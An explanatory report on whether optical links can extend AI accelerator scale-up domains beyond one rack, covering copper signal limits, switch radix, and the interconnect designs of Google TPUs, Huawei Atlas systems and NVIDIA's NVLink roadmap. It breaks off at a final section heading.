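# Would optical scale-up links extend coherent AI training domains beyond a single rack?

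## What is a scale-up domain, and why has it usually stopped at one rack?

Companies train large AI models on clusters of thousands of accelerators, which are chips built for AI computation, such as NVIDIA's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Huawei's NPUs. Very fast links join these chips into groups called scale-up domains, in which each accelerator can use the others almost as parts of one machine. A slower, more general network, the scale-out network, connects the groups into a cluster. In NVIDIA's systems, a scale-up domain has usually extended no further than one rack, a cabinet about two metres tall, because its links are copper and a fast electrical signal fades within a metre or two of wire. Glass fibre can carry the same data as light for hundreds of metres, and Google and Huawei already use optical links to build domains of hundreds to thousands of chips. It is not yet clear whether such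 domains will become common, or how training would change if they did.

### Why training takes many chips

Training a model takes enough chips to hold it in memory and enough to finish in a tolerable time. *Towards Scale-Up Networking* (Xu, Su and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers in Hong Kong and at Huawei, Tencent and Alibaba, calculates both numbers for Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters (the values that training adjusts). It assumes that training stores 16 bytes per parameter, which covers the parameter itself, its gradient (the correction computed at each step) and the running records of the optimiser (the routine that applies the corrections). The total is about 6.5 terabytes. An NVIDIA H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, and the survey counts 80% of that as usable, so 102 GPUs would hold all of this data.

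Time is much the harsher constraint. A common rule of thumb puts the arithmetic of training at six operations per parameter per token, a token being a word or a fragment of one. The number of chips is then

chips = (6 × parameters × tokens) ÷ (utilisation × peak speed × time)

where utilisation is the share of peak arithmetic that training actually uses. With 15.6 trillion tokens, 40% utilisation and 60 days, the answer is 18,478 H100s. Meta reported using more than 16,000, so the estimate is about right.

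Engineers divide the work among the chips in four ways, and usually combine several:

- Data parallelism gives each group of chips its own copy of the model and a different share of the training data. The groups then pool their gradients, so that every copy stays the same.
- Pipeline parallelism gives each group a run of successive layers. Each group passes its results to the next, like stations on an assembly line.
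- Tensor parallelism splits the matrices inside a single layer. The chips have to combine their partial results repeatedly within every layer, and they wait while they do it.
- Expert parallelism applies to mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to only a few of many expert sub-networks. The experts sit on different chips, and tokens travel out to them and back.

Tensor and expert parallelism put the heaviest demands on the links, and Xu and colleagues recommend keeping both inside the fastest domain where possible. The other two types tolerate slower connections better. Meta split each layer of Llama 3.1 across eight chips and the stack of layers across sixteen groups, so one copy of the model takes 128 chips. By the survey's figures, 145 copies train in parallel. A job that needs 18,000 chips therefore does not need a scale-up domain of that size, and any case for larger domains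 has to rest on the traffic inside each copy.

### Scale-up against scale-out

The GB300 NVL72, a rack with 72 NVIDIA GPUs, is a convenient baseline. NVIDIA's slide deck *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* shows 18 trays with four GPUs each and nine trays with two switch chips each. NVLink, the company's scale-up interconnect, gives every GPU 1.8 terabytes per second (TB/s) of bandwidth, or 130 TB/s for the whole rack. The slides label the rack a "Fully Copper Domain".

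The 1.8 TB/s counts traffic in both directions, as the server builder AMAX (2024) states for the preceding model, the GB200, so a GPU can send 0.9 TB/s. Xu and colleagues report that a current scale-out network adapter reaches 800 gigabits per second (Gb/s) per port, which is 0.1 TB/s each way, and several accelerators may have to share it. A GPU with one port to itself can therefore send data nine times as fast over scale-up links as over the scale-out network. Comparing the 1.8 TB/s with the port's one-way rate would overstate that ratio by a factor of two.

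Scale-up and scale-out links also differ in latency, the delay before data arrives, though by less than they differ in bandwidth. APNIC's *Scale up fabrics* (2025), published by the Asia-Pacific internet registry, calculates a round trip of about 0.94 microseconds for one accelerator to read another's memory through a single switch. Most of that time is spent converting data into a signal and back at each end of each link; five metres of copper account for only 23 nanoseconds. For Ethernet, the most common scale-out technology, Tom's Hardware's *UALink roadmap plots course to optimized AI data center interconnects* gives two microseconds or more. Scale-out transfers also typically need software to set them up before data can move, which can raise the delay to tens of microseconds, according to APNIC, whereas a scale-up fabric handles reads and writes entirely in hardware.

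Predictable transfer times matter about as much as speed. To hide communication delays, training software starts a transfer early and computes something else meanwhile, but this overlap can be planned only if the transfer time is roughly known. In a scale-out network, thousands of machines connect through several layers of switches, and delays vary as traffic queues there.

Xu and colleagues define the effective size of a scale-up domain as the number of accelerators over which the fabric can sustain the bandwidth and bounded delay that the work requires. A thousand chips on one fabric would not count as a thousand-chip domain if the fabric could not meet those requirements under load. The definition sets no fixed number of chips and does not mention racks.

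### What "coherent" means

People use "coherent" of at least three different properties of a group of chips.

Hardware cache coherence is the strictest form of coherence. A chip keeps copies of recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. When one chip changes its copy of an item, any copy on another chip becomes out of date. In a cache-coherent system, the hardware automatically corrects or discards the outdated copy. Xu and colleagues list this as an unsolved problem for hundreds of accelerators. Sending every change to all chips creates traffic that grows with the domain, while keeping a directory of which chip holds what takes up a great deal of memory.

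A shared address space is weaker than cache coherence. Each chip can read and write the others' memory directly with ordinary load and store instructions, but the software must ensure that no chip reads a value before another has finished writing it.

In the loosest sense, "coherent training" means that all the chips in a job work in step. They finish a round, pool their gradients and then start the next. Clusters of many thousands of chips already do this across scale-out networks, so coherent training in this sense has long extended beyond a single rack.

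NVLink provides the shared address space. According to NVIDIA's *Programming Systems with Multiple GPUs*, a program running on one GPU can follow a pointer into another's memory, but the programmer must add explicit synchronisation to ensure that reads and writes happen in the right order. NVIDIA's *CUDA C++ Memory Model* states that the result is undefined if two threads access the same data without proper synchronisation and at least one of them changes it. It also warns that synchronising adds more overhead the further apart the threads are, and most across several GPUs. When the GPUs belong to different servers, a separate service must first arrange the sharing. As NVIDIA describes it, one server exports a handle to a block of memory and the others import it, after which their GPUs turn ordinary memory accesses into NVLink packets.

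*Spy in the GPU-box* (2022), a security study, timed reads over NVLink on an earlier generation of NVIDIA GPUs. It found that the data was held in the main (L2) cache of the GPU that owned the memory and never entered the L2 cache of the GPU that requested it. This avoids the coherence problem at this level, because there is no second L2 copy to go stale, but every such read has to cross the link. Later GPUs may behave differently.

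The weaker guarantee seems to be enough for AI. Accelerators seldom modify the same memory at the same moment, so APNIC does not count cache coherence as a hard requirement. UALink, a rival standard from a consortium of chip and cloud companies, also uses a weaker guarantee. The UALink Consortium's *UALink 1.0 Specification Webinar* (2025) describes direct loads and stores with "software coherency". From here on, a coherent domain means a scale-up domain that software can program as one machine, usually with direct access to the memory of other chips. It need not have full hardware cache coherence.

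"Coherent optics" is a telecoms term for encoding data in the phase of a light wave as well as its strength. It is unrelated to the coherence of a scale-up domain, and coherent optics are neither necessary nor sufficient to make a domain coherent. The technique suits long distances, and *Co-design of Silicon Microring Modulator beyond 200 Gb/s per Lane* (2026) places coherent transport on links of tens to thousands of kilometres between data centres.

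### Why copper stops at the rack

An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a wire, and it weakens faster at higher frequencies. To send more data down one lane (a pair of wires in each direction), the transmitter has to change the signal more often, which raises the frequency. Increasing a lane's speed therefore shortens the distance it can carry a signal.

Blackburn, in *The 1.2-Meter Challenge*, calculates how signal loss limits the length of a copper cable. He works for Astera Labs, which sells connectivity chips for such systems, but the arithmetic is easy to follow. Going from 112 to 224 Gb/s, the raw signalling rate of what vendors sell as a 200 Gb/s lane, doubles the critical frequency from 26 to 53 gigahertz. At 53 gigahertz a thin copper cable loses about 10 decibels per metre, so roughly a tenth of the power remains after each metre. The loss budget for the whole path from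 chip to chip is 40 decibels, which leaves the receiver one ten-thousandth of the power. A cable of 1.2 metres, typical of a rack that has its switches among its GPUs, uses 12.3 decibels. The remaining 28 or so must cover the circuit boards, the connectors, the chip packages, and a margin for heat and ageing. At 1.75 metres the cable alone uses nearly 18 decibels, and beyond two metres, by Blackburn's account, thin passive cable no longer fits the budget.

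Thicker cable loses about 30% less signal, but a bundle of it takes up 50% more space, and space behind the rack is scarce. At 200 Gb/s per lane, a GPU that sends 0.9 TB/s needs 36 lanes in each direction, or 72 pairs of wire in total. A rack of 72 GPUs therefore needs 5,184 pairs, which share the back of the rack with power bars and cooling pipes. Slower lanes would reach further, but the same bandwidth would need more wires and more connections along the edge of the chip, where memory already takes up much of the room.

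The Ethernet standards show the same decline over four generations. Kochuparambil and Weaver (2026), in *Proposed Copper Cable Objective for 400G per lane*, list the reach that each standard set out to guarantee:

| Data rate per lane | Copper cable reach, at least |
|---|---|
| 25 Gb/s | 5 m |
| 50 Gb/s | 3 m |
| 100 Gb/s | 2 m |
| 200 Gb/s | 1 m |

These are design targets, and a careful builder can beat them, as Blackburn's longer cables suggest. But they are close to the dimensions of a rack, which is about two metres tall and 0.6 to 0.7 metres wide. A one-metre cable from a switch in the middle reaches the top and bottom of the rack, and perhaps the middle of the next one, but not racks farther down the row. Xu and colleagues conclude that passive copper at 200 Gb/s per lane cannot span typical distances between racks.

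Opinions differ on how far passive copper will reach at the next doubling, to 448 Gb/s. *Accelerating Frontier MoE Training with 3D Integrated Optics* (2025), a simulation study from the optical-interconnect company Lightmatter, projects a reach of only tens of centimetres. Kochuparambil and Weaver, who work for the network-equipment makers Cisco and Arista, want the standard to keep a reach of one metre, and their supporters include engineers from the connector makers TE, Molex and Samtec. Both sides have a commercial interest in the outcome. If Lightmatter's projection is right, copper will struggle to serve even a full rack.

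Scale-up domains usually stop at one rack for good reasons, but there are exceptions. NVIDIA documents a version of the GB200 NVL72 that spreads its 72 GPUs over two racks. Copper also reaches further with electronics in the cable. A redriver boosts the signal, while a more elaborate retimer reads the signal and sends out a clean copy. Marvell describes powered copper cables of 2 to 2.5 metres at 200 Gb/s per lane, and Converge Digest reported in 2025 on a redriver chip from Nubis that extends this to four metres. Marvell has also announced a nine-metre cable, long enough to cross seven racks, though its 800 Gb/s is the total for the cable, not the speed per lane. These are vendors' own figures. The electronics also cost money and use power. *VCSEL-based CPO for Scale-Up in A.I. Datacenter* (2026) puts the extra energy of retiming at 1.1 picojoules per bit for three metres. Still, powered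 copper is a real competitor to optics for a domain of two or three neighbouring racks.

### The other limit: ports on the switch

The number of ports on each switch chip, called its radix, limits an NVL72 to 72 GPUs, so longer cables alone would not let a 73rd join. Each GPU has 18 NVLink ports and the rack has 18 switch chips, so every GPU has one link to every switch chip and can reach any other GPU through exactly one switch. Each switch chip has 72 ports, and the 72 GPUs fill them. This limit applies whether the links are copper or optical.

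A builder who wants more GPUs has a few ways around this, each with a drawback. One is to use a switch with more ports. APNIC suggested in 2025 that the first UALink switch chips might have 512 ports of 200 Gb/s each. Another way is to split each port into two slower ones. An NVLink switch chip with 144 half-speed ports could serve 144 GPUs, but each GPU would need links to 36 switch chips to keep its bandwidth, so doubling the number of GPUs also doubles the number of switch chips.

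The usual way to build a domain past a certain size is with a two-tier fabric, in which a second layer of switches connects the first. If each 72-port chip in the lower layer gives half its ports to GPUs and half to the upper layer, the fabric can connect up to 2,592 GPUs. Traffic between distant GPUs then crosses three switches instead of one. Based on APNIC's component delays, the two extra switches and their links add about 450 nanoseconds each way, which nearly doubles the original 471. Each metre of fibre adds about five nanoseconds more. Xu and colleagues say that a second tier also brings uneven paths, more contention between the layers and harder recovery from faults. Some standards avoid a second tier. The UALink specification excludes links between switches, which limits a domain to one tier and 1,024 accelerators, and a slide in the consortium's webinar recommended ordinary Ethernet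 for anything beyond four racks.

Google's TPUs are instead connected in a torus, a grid of direct links that wraps around at the edges. A torus needs no packet switches between the chips, so switch radix does not limit the size of the domain. However, data for a distant chip has to pass through the chips in between, and the path gets longer as the grid grows.

Optics may ease the radix problem indirectly. *Scaling Inference Prefill with High-Radix Photonic Interconnects* (2026) puts the practical limit of electrical domains at 72 to 144 GPUs. It argues that stacking chips on top of optical converters would give each chip far more bandwidth and more ports, enough for domains of over 1,152 GPUs. These gains would require new switches and new packaging, so replacing copper cables with fibre would not be enough to achieve them.

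### Where the light comes in

IEEE (2024), the body that sets Ethernet standards, specifies a reach of one metre over copper and 500 metres or two kilometres over fibre, all at 200 Gb/s per lane. Chips still compute with electricity, so every optical link needs a converter at each end. The main design choice is how far the electrical signal travels before it reaches a converter.

In a copper link, the signal travels from the accelerator chip through its package, the circuit board, a connector and the cable to the switch, where it passes through a connector, board and package to reach the switch chip. A pluggable transceiver replaces only the cable. It is a finger-sized module that plugs into the edge of the device, so the electrical signal still has to cross the board to reach it. Technicians can swap out a failed module.

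Co-packaged optics (CPO) put the converter in the same package as the switch or accelerator chip, which shortens the electrical path to millimetres. NVIDIA places its optical engines directly beside the switch chip and says this reduces power use and delay. However, the converter can no longer simply be unplugged.

An optical circuit switch (OCS) sits in the fibre path between the converters. It redirects light, typically with tiny mirrors, without reading the data, so it works at any lane speed. But each incoming fibre connects to only one outgoing fibre until the mirrors move. An OCS therefore does not replace the NVLink packet switches in an NVL72, which can send consecutive packets to different GPUs. It is used to rewire a cluster between jobs or after a fault, as Google does to keep the healthy parts of a TPU system in service.

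Kochuparambil and Weaver present a forecast, drawing on the market-research firm 650 Group, in which scale-up links between racks start with pluggable transceivers and then move to co-packaged optics. Inside the rack, copper dominates today, and co-packaged optics are forecast to take over later.

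## Have optical links already carried scale-up domains beyond a rack?

Google has used optical links to run scale-up domains across many racks since TPU v4, which it announced in 2021. Huawei has sold optically linked multi-rack domains since 2025. NVIDIA has designed several such systems but sold few, if any. Google's domains are the largest, but they are toruses, and a 9,600-chip torus behaves differently from a larger NVL72.

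### Google: copper inside a block, optical switches between blocks

A full TPU v4 system, which Google calls a pod, has 4,096 chips in a 16 × 16 × 16 three-dimensional torus. Each chip has six links, one in each direction along the three axes. The pod consists of 64 cubes of 4 × 4 × 4 chips. Each cube fills one rack, so copper can connect the chips inside it.

The chips on the outside of a cube have 96 links left over, 16 on each face, which run over fibre to optical circuit switches. Google connects matching positions on opposite faces to the same switch, so the top-left links from every cube's right and left faces all end at one switch. By tilting its mirrors, that switch can join the link on any cube's right face to the matching link on any other cube's left face. It can also join a cube to itself, which closes the ring. Each of the 16 positions has one switch for each of the three axes,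 so 48 switches serve the whole pod.

This arrangement needs little fibre. Each chip has six links and shares each one with a neighbour, so a cube accounts for 192 links. Its 96 optical connections to other cubes count as 48 of these, because two cubes share each one. So three quarters of the pod's links are copper. By contrast, if an NVL72's switches were in another rack, all its links would have to be optical.

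The mirrors also let Google divide a pod into smaller toruses, called slices, for separate jobs. According to ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*, slices of the newest system can have any size or shape, and the switches can leave out failed chips. The cubes in a slice do not have to be next to each other, because the mirrors determine which ones are linked.

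Google reported in 2022 that it had used these domains to train PaLM, then its largest language model. The training ran on 3,072 chips in each of two TPU v4 pods, and the slower data-centre network connected the pods.

Later pods are larger. Xu and colleagues list Ironwood, the seventh generation, at 9,216 chips in a torus, and ServeTheHome says customers already have it. A pod of TPU 8t, the eighth-generation training chip, has 9,600 chips across 300 racks. That is only 4% more chips than Ironwood, but link bandwidth doubled, according to Vahdat in *Our eighth generation TPUs*. He gives 19.2 terabits per second (Tb/s) for the sister chip, TPU 8i, which is also twice Ironwood's figure, so TPU 8t should have the same bandwidth, equal to 2.4 TB/s per chip. If that figure counts both directions, as Google's usually do, a chip can send 1.2 TB/s, compared with 0.9 TB/s for a GPU in an NVL72. Vahdat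 announced the two chips in April 2026 and promised general availability later that year.

*Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026) describes a different layout for TPU 8i, called Boardfly. Four chips share a board, and copper cables directly connect every pair of boards in a group of eight, or 32 chips. Optical circuit switches then connect 36 groups into a pod. Each board has 16 outward links and uses 11 of them within its group. That leaves five per board, or 40 per group, which is enough for a direct optical link to each of the 35 other groups. The pod has 1,152 chips, of which up to 1,024 are active at a time.

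Any two chips in a Boardfly pod are at most seven hops apart, where a hop is one link between two chips. In an 8 × 8 × 16 torus, which also has 1,024 chips, the farthest chip is halfway around the ring in each dimension, or 4 + 4 + 8 = 16 hops away. Google says the shorter paths cut latency by up to 50% in communication-heavy work. However, it designed TPU 8i mainly for serving models and for post-training (refining a model after its main training run), and it kept the torus for the main run.

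### Huawei: switches and fibre

Huawei's first large optical domain, the Atlas 900 A3 SuperPoD, uses packet switches instead of a torus. It connects up to 384 Ascend 910C chips, and Huawei's cloud division rents it out under its better-known name, CloudMatrix384. Xu and colleagues describe a two-tier fabric that is optical throughout. Unlike in a torus, no chip has a favoured set of neighbours.

Huawei had two reasons to use optical links. Eric Xu (2025), in *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech at the company's annual conference, said that copper could connect two cabinets at most. He also said that Huawei lacks access to the most advanced chip production, a result of export controls, and that it combines more chips to compensate.

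Huawei counted more than 300 of these SuperPoDs in use in September 2025. A year later it counted over 1,000, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry's first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). If each had the full 384 chips, that would be at least 384,000 accelerators, but some may be smaller, and both counts come from Huawei. Even so, this is the best evidence that a switched optical domain of several hundred chips can be an ordinary commercial product.

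The Atlas 950 was to be far larger. Eric Xu announced in 2025 that it would have 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets, 32 of them purely for communications equipment, on 1,000 square metres of floor. Each chip would have 2 TB/s of bandwidth to the others, with a latency of 2.1 microseconds. Huawei also advertised a total bandwidth of 16 petabytes per second. This is 8,192 times 2 TB/s, and it doesn't measure how much traffic could cross from one half of the machine to the other.

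Eric Xu called the links between the cabinets all-optical. Huawei (2025) says the connections inside a cabinet are electrical and need no cables. *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号* (陶, 2026), an article for the Chinese technology site IT168, describes the same division and adds that the communications cabinets contain optical circuit switches. Chips connect directly to one another on a board, then across boards, then between racks, and customers can add chips 64 at a time. Huawei specifies that all 8,192 chips can communicate "without convergence", meaning that the network does not narrow as it grows, but it has not backed this with measurements from a machine of that size.

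The Atlas 950 reached the market in 2026, but apparently at an eighth of the announced size. Huawei said in September that the system had entered commercial use. Its cloud service based on Ascend 950 clusters opened in China on 30 September and to foreign customers on 30 November, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). ServerNews' *Huawei представила первый «экспортный» ИИ-кластер на базе ускорителей Ascend 950DT* (2026) reported that the first computing centre with the 950DT chip, which cost about $150 million, had begun operating in mid-November.

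The machine that Huawei first exhibited in Shanghai in July had 16 compute cabinets and 1,024 chips. *Huawei Massing 8,192-Chip Supernode Strategic Offensive to Smash Computing Bottlenecks* (2026) gives the same configuration for a demonstration planned for October. 董 and 白 (2026), reporters for the state news agency Xinhua, write in *华为发布新一代AI算力基础设施* that this generation supports at most 1,024 chips. That contradicts Huawei's own figure, but they may have meant the version on sale. None of these reports describes a working Atlas 950 with 8,192 chips.

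Huawei quotes a round trip of three microseconds for the 1,024-chip version. That is about three times APNIC's estimate for a read through a single switch, and close to Ethernet's latency.

Plans for the next generation have also shrunk. In 2025 Eric Xu promised an Atlas 960 with 15,488 chips in 220 cabinets by the end of 2027, but the system Huawei presented in September 2026 has 4,096 chips. Huawei calls this system the Atlas 960E on its event page, so the larger Atlas 960 may still follow. The 960E uses near-packaged optics, a design between pluggable and co-packaged optics in which the converter sits a few centimetres from the accelerator.

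The 960E also indicates how much optical hardware a switched domain of this size needs. Huawei says that 5,500 of its new converters replace pluggable transceivers running at 800 Gb/s. TechNode puts the number of transceivers replaced at 40,000, whereas 杨 (2026), in *华为在2026全联接大会发布昇腾960超节点，采用NPO技术*, puts it at 48,000. Each converter carries 7.2 Tb/s, as much as nine such transceivers, so 5,500 converters would replace about 49,500, which is closer to the higher figure. With pluggable parts, the machine would need about 12 transceivers for every accelerator.

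### NVIDIA: designed, but hardly sold

NVIDIA announced its first optical NVLink domain in 2022. It was to connect 256 H100 GPUs, eight in each of 32 servers. The links inside each server were electrical, and pluggable transceivers carried NVLink over fibre from the servers to a second layer of switches. Only half of the bandwidth continued past the server, so a GPU could send 450 GB/s to the seven others in its server but 225 GB/s to the 248 in other servers.

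The DGX GH200, which followed in 2023, removed this bottleneck. It also had 256 GPUs, but its two layers of switches let each GPU communicate with any other at the full 450 GB/s. The first layer used copper links and the second used optical cables.

Neither design sold in volume. Buyers of H100s generally connected their eight-GPU servers with InfiniBand or Ethernet. By the end of 2023 NVIDIA was offering a copper-linked rack with 32 GH200 chips, and in March 2024 it announced the NVL72. The most likely reason for the change is that the 256-GPU designs needed a second layer of switches and thousands of transceivers, which were expensive, while a copper rack could give each GPU twice the bandwidth within a smaller group. NVLink's ability to run over fibre does not seem to have been the problem.

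For the Blackwell generation, NVIDIA built a prototype with 576 GPUs, eight times as many as an NVL72. It again used pluggable transceivers, and their cost was a drawback. In *Nvidia*, an analysis for the research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Xie and Nishball (2026) describe a planned successor with the same number of GPUs, which uses copper inside each of its eight racks and co-packaged optics between them. They expect NVIDIA to make only a few for testing.

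The table below compares these systems, with the copper NVL72 as a baseline. The longest path is counted in links, so a route through one switch counts as two. For Ironwood and TPU 8t, the figure is for the most compact torus that can be built from 64-chip cubes, which is 16 × 24 × 24 for Ironwood and 20 × 20 × 24 for TPU 8t.

| System | Chips | Topology | Quoted bandwidth per chip | Longest path | Status in late 2026 |
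|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 72 | One tier of switches | 1.8 TB/s | 2 | On sale, all copper |
| H100 NVLink design (2022) | 256 | Two tiers | 0.9 TB/s in a server, 0.45 beyond | 4 | Not sold in volume |
| DGX GH200 (2023) | 256 | Two tiers | 0.9 TB/s | 4 | Not sold in volume |
| Blackwell NVL576 | 576 | Two tiers | Up to 1.8 TB/s | 4 | Prototype |
| CloudMatrix384 | 384 | Two tiers | About 0.8 TB/s | 4 | Over 1,000 in use, by Huawei's count |
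| Atlas 950 | 1,024 shown, 8,192 announced | Direct links and switches | 2 TB/s | Not published | On sale |
| Atlas 960E | 4,096 | Not published in detail | Not published | Not published | Announced |
| TPU v4 | 4,096 | Torus | About 0.6 TB/s | 24 | In use |
| Ironwood | 9,216 | Torus | 1.2 TB/s | 32 | In use |
| TPU 8t | 9,600 | Torus | 2.4 TB/s | 32 | Availability promised for 2026 |
| TPU 8i | 1,152 | Boardfly | 2.4 TB/s | 7 | Availability promised for 2026 |

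### Is a torus of 9,600 chips one domain?

In an NVL72, any GPU can send its full 0.9 TB/s to any other GPU, so it hardly matters which GPU holds which part of the model. Placement matters a great deal in a torus like the TPU 8t's, where a chip can send 1.2 TB/s in total but only 0.2 TB/s over each of its six links. Data for a distant chip also takes up capacity on every link along the way.

How much this matters depends on the traffic. Many training operations, such as pooling gradients, can run as a ring, in which each chip passes data only to the next one. A torus suits this pattern well because every link is busy and no data travels further than one hop. The bandwidth per chip stays the same whether the torus has 64 chips or 9,600, although a longer ring takes more steps.

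Expert parallelism is the hard case because any chip may have to send tokens to any other. The limit is fairly easy to calculate if each chip spreads its data evenly over all the chips in the torus. Let *k* be the number of chips in the longest ring, *B* each chip's total sending bandwidth, and *r* the rate at which each chip sends its own data.

- Along a ring of *k* chips, data travels *k*/4 links on average.
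- Half of it goes each way round, so each link carries *r* × *k*/8 in each direction.
- A link can carry *B*/6, because a chip divides its bandwidth among six links.
- The rate *r* therefore cannot exceed 4*B*/(3*k*).

With *B* at 1.2 TB/s, a TPU 8t slice has the following limits. These limits are for perfect routing and no overhead, so real rates would be lower.

| Chips in the slice | Shape | Longest path | Most that each chip can send to all others |
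|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 4 × 4 × 4 | 6 | 400 GB/s |
| 512 | 8 × 8 × 8 | 12 | 200 GB/s |
| 1,024 | 8 × 8 × 16 | 16 | 100 GB/s |
| 4,096 | 16 × 16 × 16 | 24 | 100 GB/s |
| 9,600 | 20 × 20 × 24 | 32 | 67 GB/s |

The equivalent limit in an NVL72 is 900 GB/s. Across a whole pod, each TPU 8t chip therefore has about a thirteenth of the all-to-all bandwidth of a GPU in an NVL72, even though the TPU's links have more total bandwidth.

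Xu and colleagues estimate how much bandwidth a real workload needs, using DeepSeek-V3, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token to eight of 256 experts. They assume that each chip sends 512 tokens at a time and has 0.5 to 1 millisecond to send them and get the results back, which requires 117 to 235 GB/s per chip. The bandwidth per chip in a slice of 512 TPU 8t chips falls within that range, and in a slice of 1,024 it falls just short. By their measure of effective size, a TPU 8t pod would be a domain of several hundred chips for this traffic, but it could be a domain of all 9,600 for ring traffic.

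Gupta and Mugazambi say that Google's scale-out network, Virgo, connects over 134,000 TPU 8t chips and can carry 47 petabits per second between its two halves, or about 44 GB/s per chip. In the scale-up fabric, a 20 × 20 × 24 torus, 800 links connect the two halves of a pod and together carry about 33 GB/s per chip, counting both directions. The scale-up fabric thus has no more bandwidth per chip between halves than Virgo does, and its advantage is in traffic between nearby chips.

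Vahdat's description of the pod as "a single, massive pool of memory" needs the same qualification. The two petabytes are divided among 9,600 chips, with 216 gigabytes on each. Software can spread a model over all of it, but a chip can reach its neighbour's memory in one hop and the farthest chip's memory in about 32.

Delays can be more predictable in a torus than in a shared network with switches. The optical switches give each job its own slice, and no other job uses that slice's links, so delays depend only on the job's own traffic. Software that takes the slice's shape into account can reduce traffic over the longer paths, for instance by placing the experts of one layer on chips that are close together.

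Google's engineers seem to see the trade-off similarly. Gupta and Mugazambi call the torus highly efficient for the exchanges between neighbours that are typical of dense training, meaning training models without separate experts. But they write that it imposes a "latency tax" when any chip may need to reach any other, as in mixture-of-experts models. Google adopted Boardfly in TPU 8i for this reason, accepting a pod with about an eighth as many chips.

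Domains in which any chip can reach any other roughly equally well are therefore much smaller, so far, than the largest pods. Among optical systems with a long record of commercial use, CloudMatrix384 comes closest to such a domain, with 384 chips, a little over five times as many as an NVL72. The Atlas 950 would raise that number to 1,024 if its network performs as Huawei specifies.

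## What have Nvidia and its rivals promised, and how firm are the dates?

NVIDIA plans to offer a domain of 576 GPUs with its 2027 chips and one of 1,152 GPUs with its 2028 chips. Each would join eight racks with optical links. SemiAnalysis expects the 576-GPU system to arrive late or in small numbers. The 1,152-GPU system relies on a new rack that SemiAnalysis says is more than a year behind schedule. NVIDIA denies any delay. As of December 2026, the domain it sells in volume is still a single rack of 72 GPUs connected with copper.

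### NVIDIA's roadmap

NVIDIA presented its current plans in March 2026 at GTC, its developer conference. They cover three GPU generations (Rubin in 2026, Rubin Ultra in 2027 and Feynman in 2028) and two rack designs. The existing rack, Oberon, holds the 72 GPUs of an NVL72. The new rack, Kyber, mounts its boards vertically and holds 144 GPUs.

NVIDIA plans to sell Rubin Ultra in domains of 72, 144 and 576 GPUs, with eight Oberon racks making up the 576-GPU domain. With Feynman, eight Kyber racks would form the NVL1152. The table compares these plans with SemiAnalysis's expectations, which Patel and colleagues gave in March and the firm revised in July.

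| System | Racks | Links | NVIDIA's date | SemiAnalysis's expectation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin NVL72 | 1 Oberon | Copper | 2026 | Has shipped |
| Rubin Ultra NVL72 | 1 Oberon | Copper | 2027 | The main Rubin Ultra product |
| Rubin Ultra NVL144 | 1 Kyber | Copper | 2027 | 2028 |
| Rubin Ultra NVL576 | 8 Oberon | Copper inside racks, optical between | 2027 | Late, or in low volume |
| Feynman NVL1152 | 8 Kyber | Optical between racks, unclear inside | 2028 | First volume use of optics, but likely to change |

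Copper racks would remain a large part of Nvidia's range even if every product arrived on time. Patel and colleagues expect all-copper Feynman systems with 72 and 144 GPUs alongside the NVL1152.

The name NVL576 has changed meaning, so older announcements are easy to misread. In 2025 it meant a single Kyber rack with 144 GPUs. NVIDIA got 576 by counting the four compute dies (separate pieces of silicon) in each GPU, as heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026) explains. As late as October 2025, NVIDIA wrote that Kyber "connects 576 Rubin Ultra GPUs". In the 2026 roadmap, NVL576 means 576 complete GPU packages, four times as many, in eight racks.

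Accounts of the March conference also disagree on when the optical system is due. NVIDIA lists NVL576 as a Rubin Ultra product, which implies 2027. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia updates data center roadmap with Rosa CPU and stacked Feynman GPUs* (2026) places it in 2028, because Feynman is the first generation whose NVLink switches will have co-packaged optics. Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive, said in the keynote that Feynman would bring scale-up over both copper and co-packaged optics "for the first time". If so, a Rubin Ultra NVL576 would be either a trial run or a system with some other kind of optics. NVIDIA's written description mentions only "direct optical connections". Patel and colleagues think co-packaged optics much more likely than pluggable transceivers, but note that NVIDIA has not confirmed it.

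### Copper inside the rack, light between racks

NVL576 has two layers of switches. Copper connects the GPUs in each rack to the first layer, and fibre connects the first layer to the second, so traffic between GPUs in the same rack stays on copper. *Driving Down The AI System Roadmap With Nvidia* (The Next Platform, 2026) points out that only the upper side of the first-layer switches needs optics, so the GPU can stay fully electrical. NVIDIA's 576-GPU Blackwell prototype, Polyphe, already has this layout.

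The second layer takes a great deal of hardware. Patel and colleagues put the bandwidth of a Rubin Ultra GPU at 14.4 Tb/s each way, or 72 lanes of 200 Gb/s, and give each switch chip 144 such lanes. For a domain that keeps its full bandwidth between racks, the sum runs as follows:

- A rack of 72 GPUs on its own needs 36 switch chips, and its GPUs fill every lane.
- To reach other racks at full speed, half the lanes on each first-layer chip have to point upward. That doubles the number of chips to 72 per rack, or 576 in all.
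- The upper layer has to accept 576 × 72 = 41,472 lanes, which takes another 288 chips.

The total is 864 switch chips for 576 GPUs, compared with 288 for eight separate racks. All 41,472 lanes between the layers are optical, equivalent to 10,368 links of 800 Gb/s with a converter at each end. NVIDIA has not said how much bandwidth it will provide between racks. It could use less hardware by reducing that bandwidth, as it did in its 256-GPU design for the H100.

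Switch ports also limit the size of a copper domain. Patel and colleagues describe the NVL288, a concept that NVIDIA's suppliers have explored, in which copper would join two adjacent Kyber racks. In a single Kyber rack, each GPU has one lane to each of 72 switch chips, so 144 GPUs use all 144 lanes on every chip. Adding another 144 GPUs would require a switch with twice as many ports, or a layout in which the GPUs have to share a smaller number of links between the racks. Patel and colleagues suspect that the next switch chip will have twice the ports, though their evidence from suppliers suggested it would not.

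### Will NVL1152 be optical throughout?

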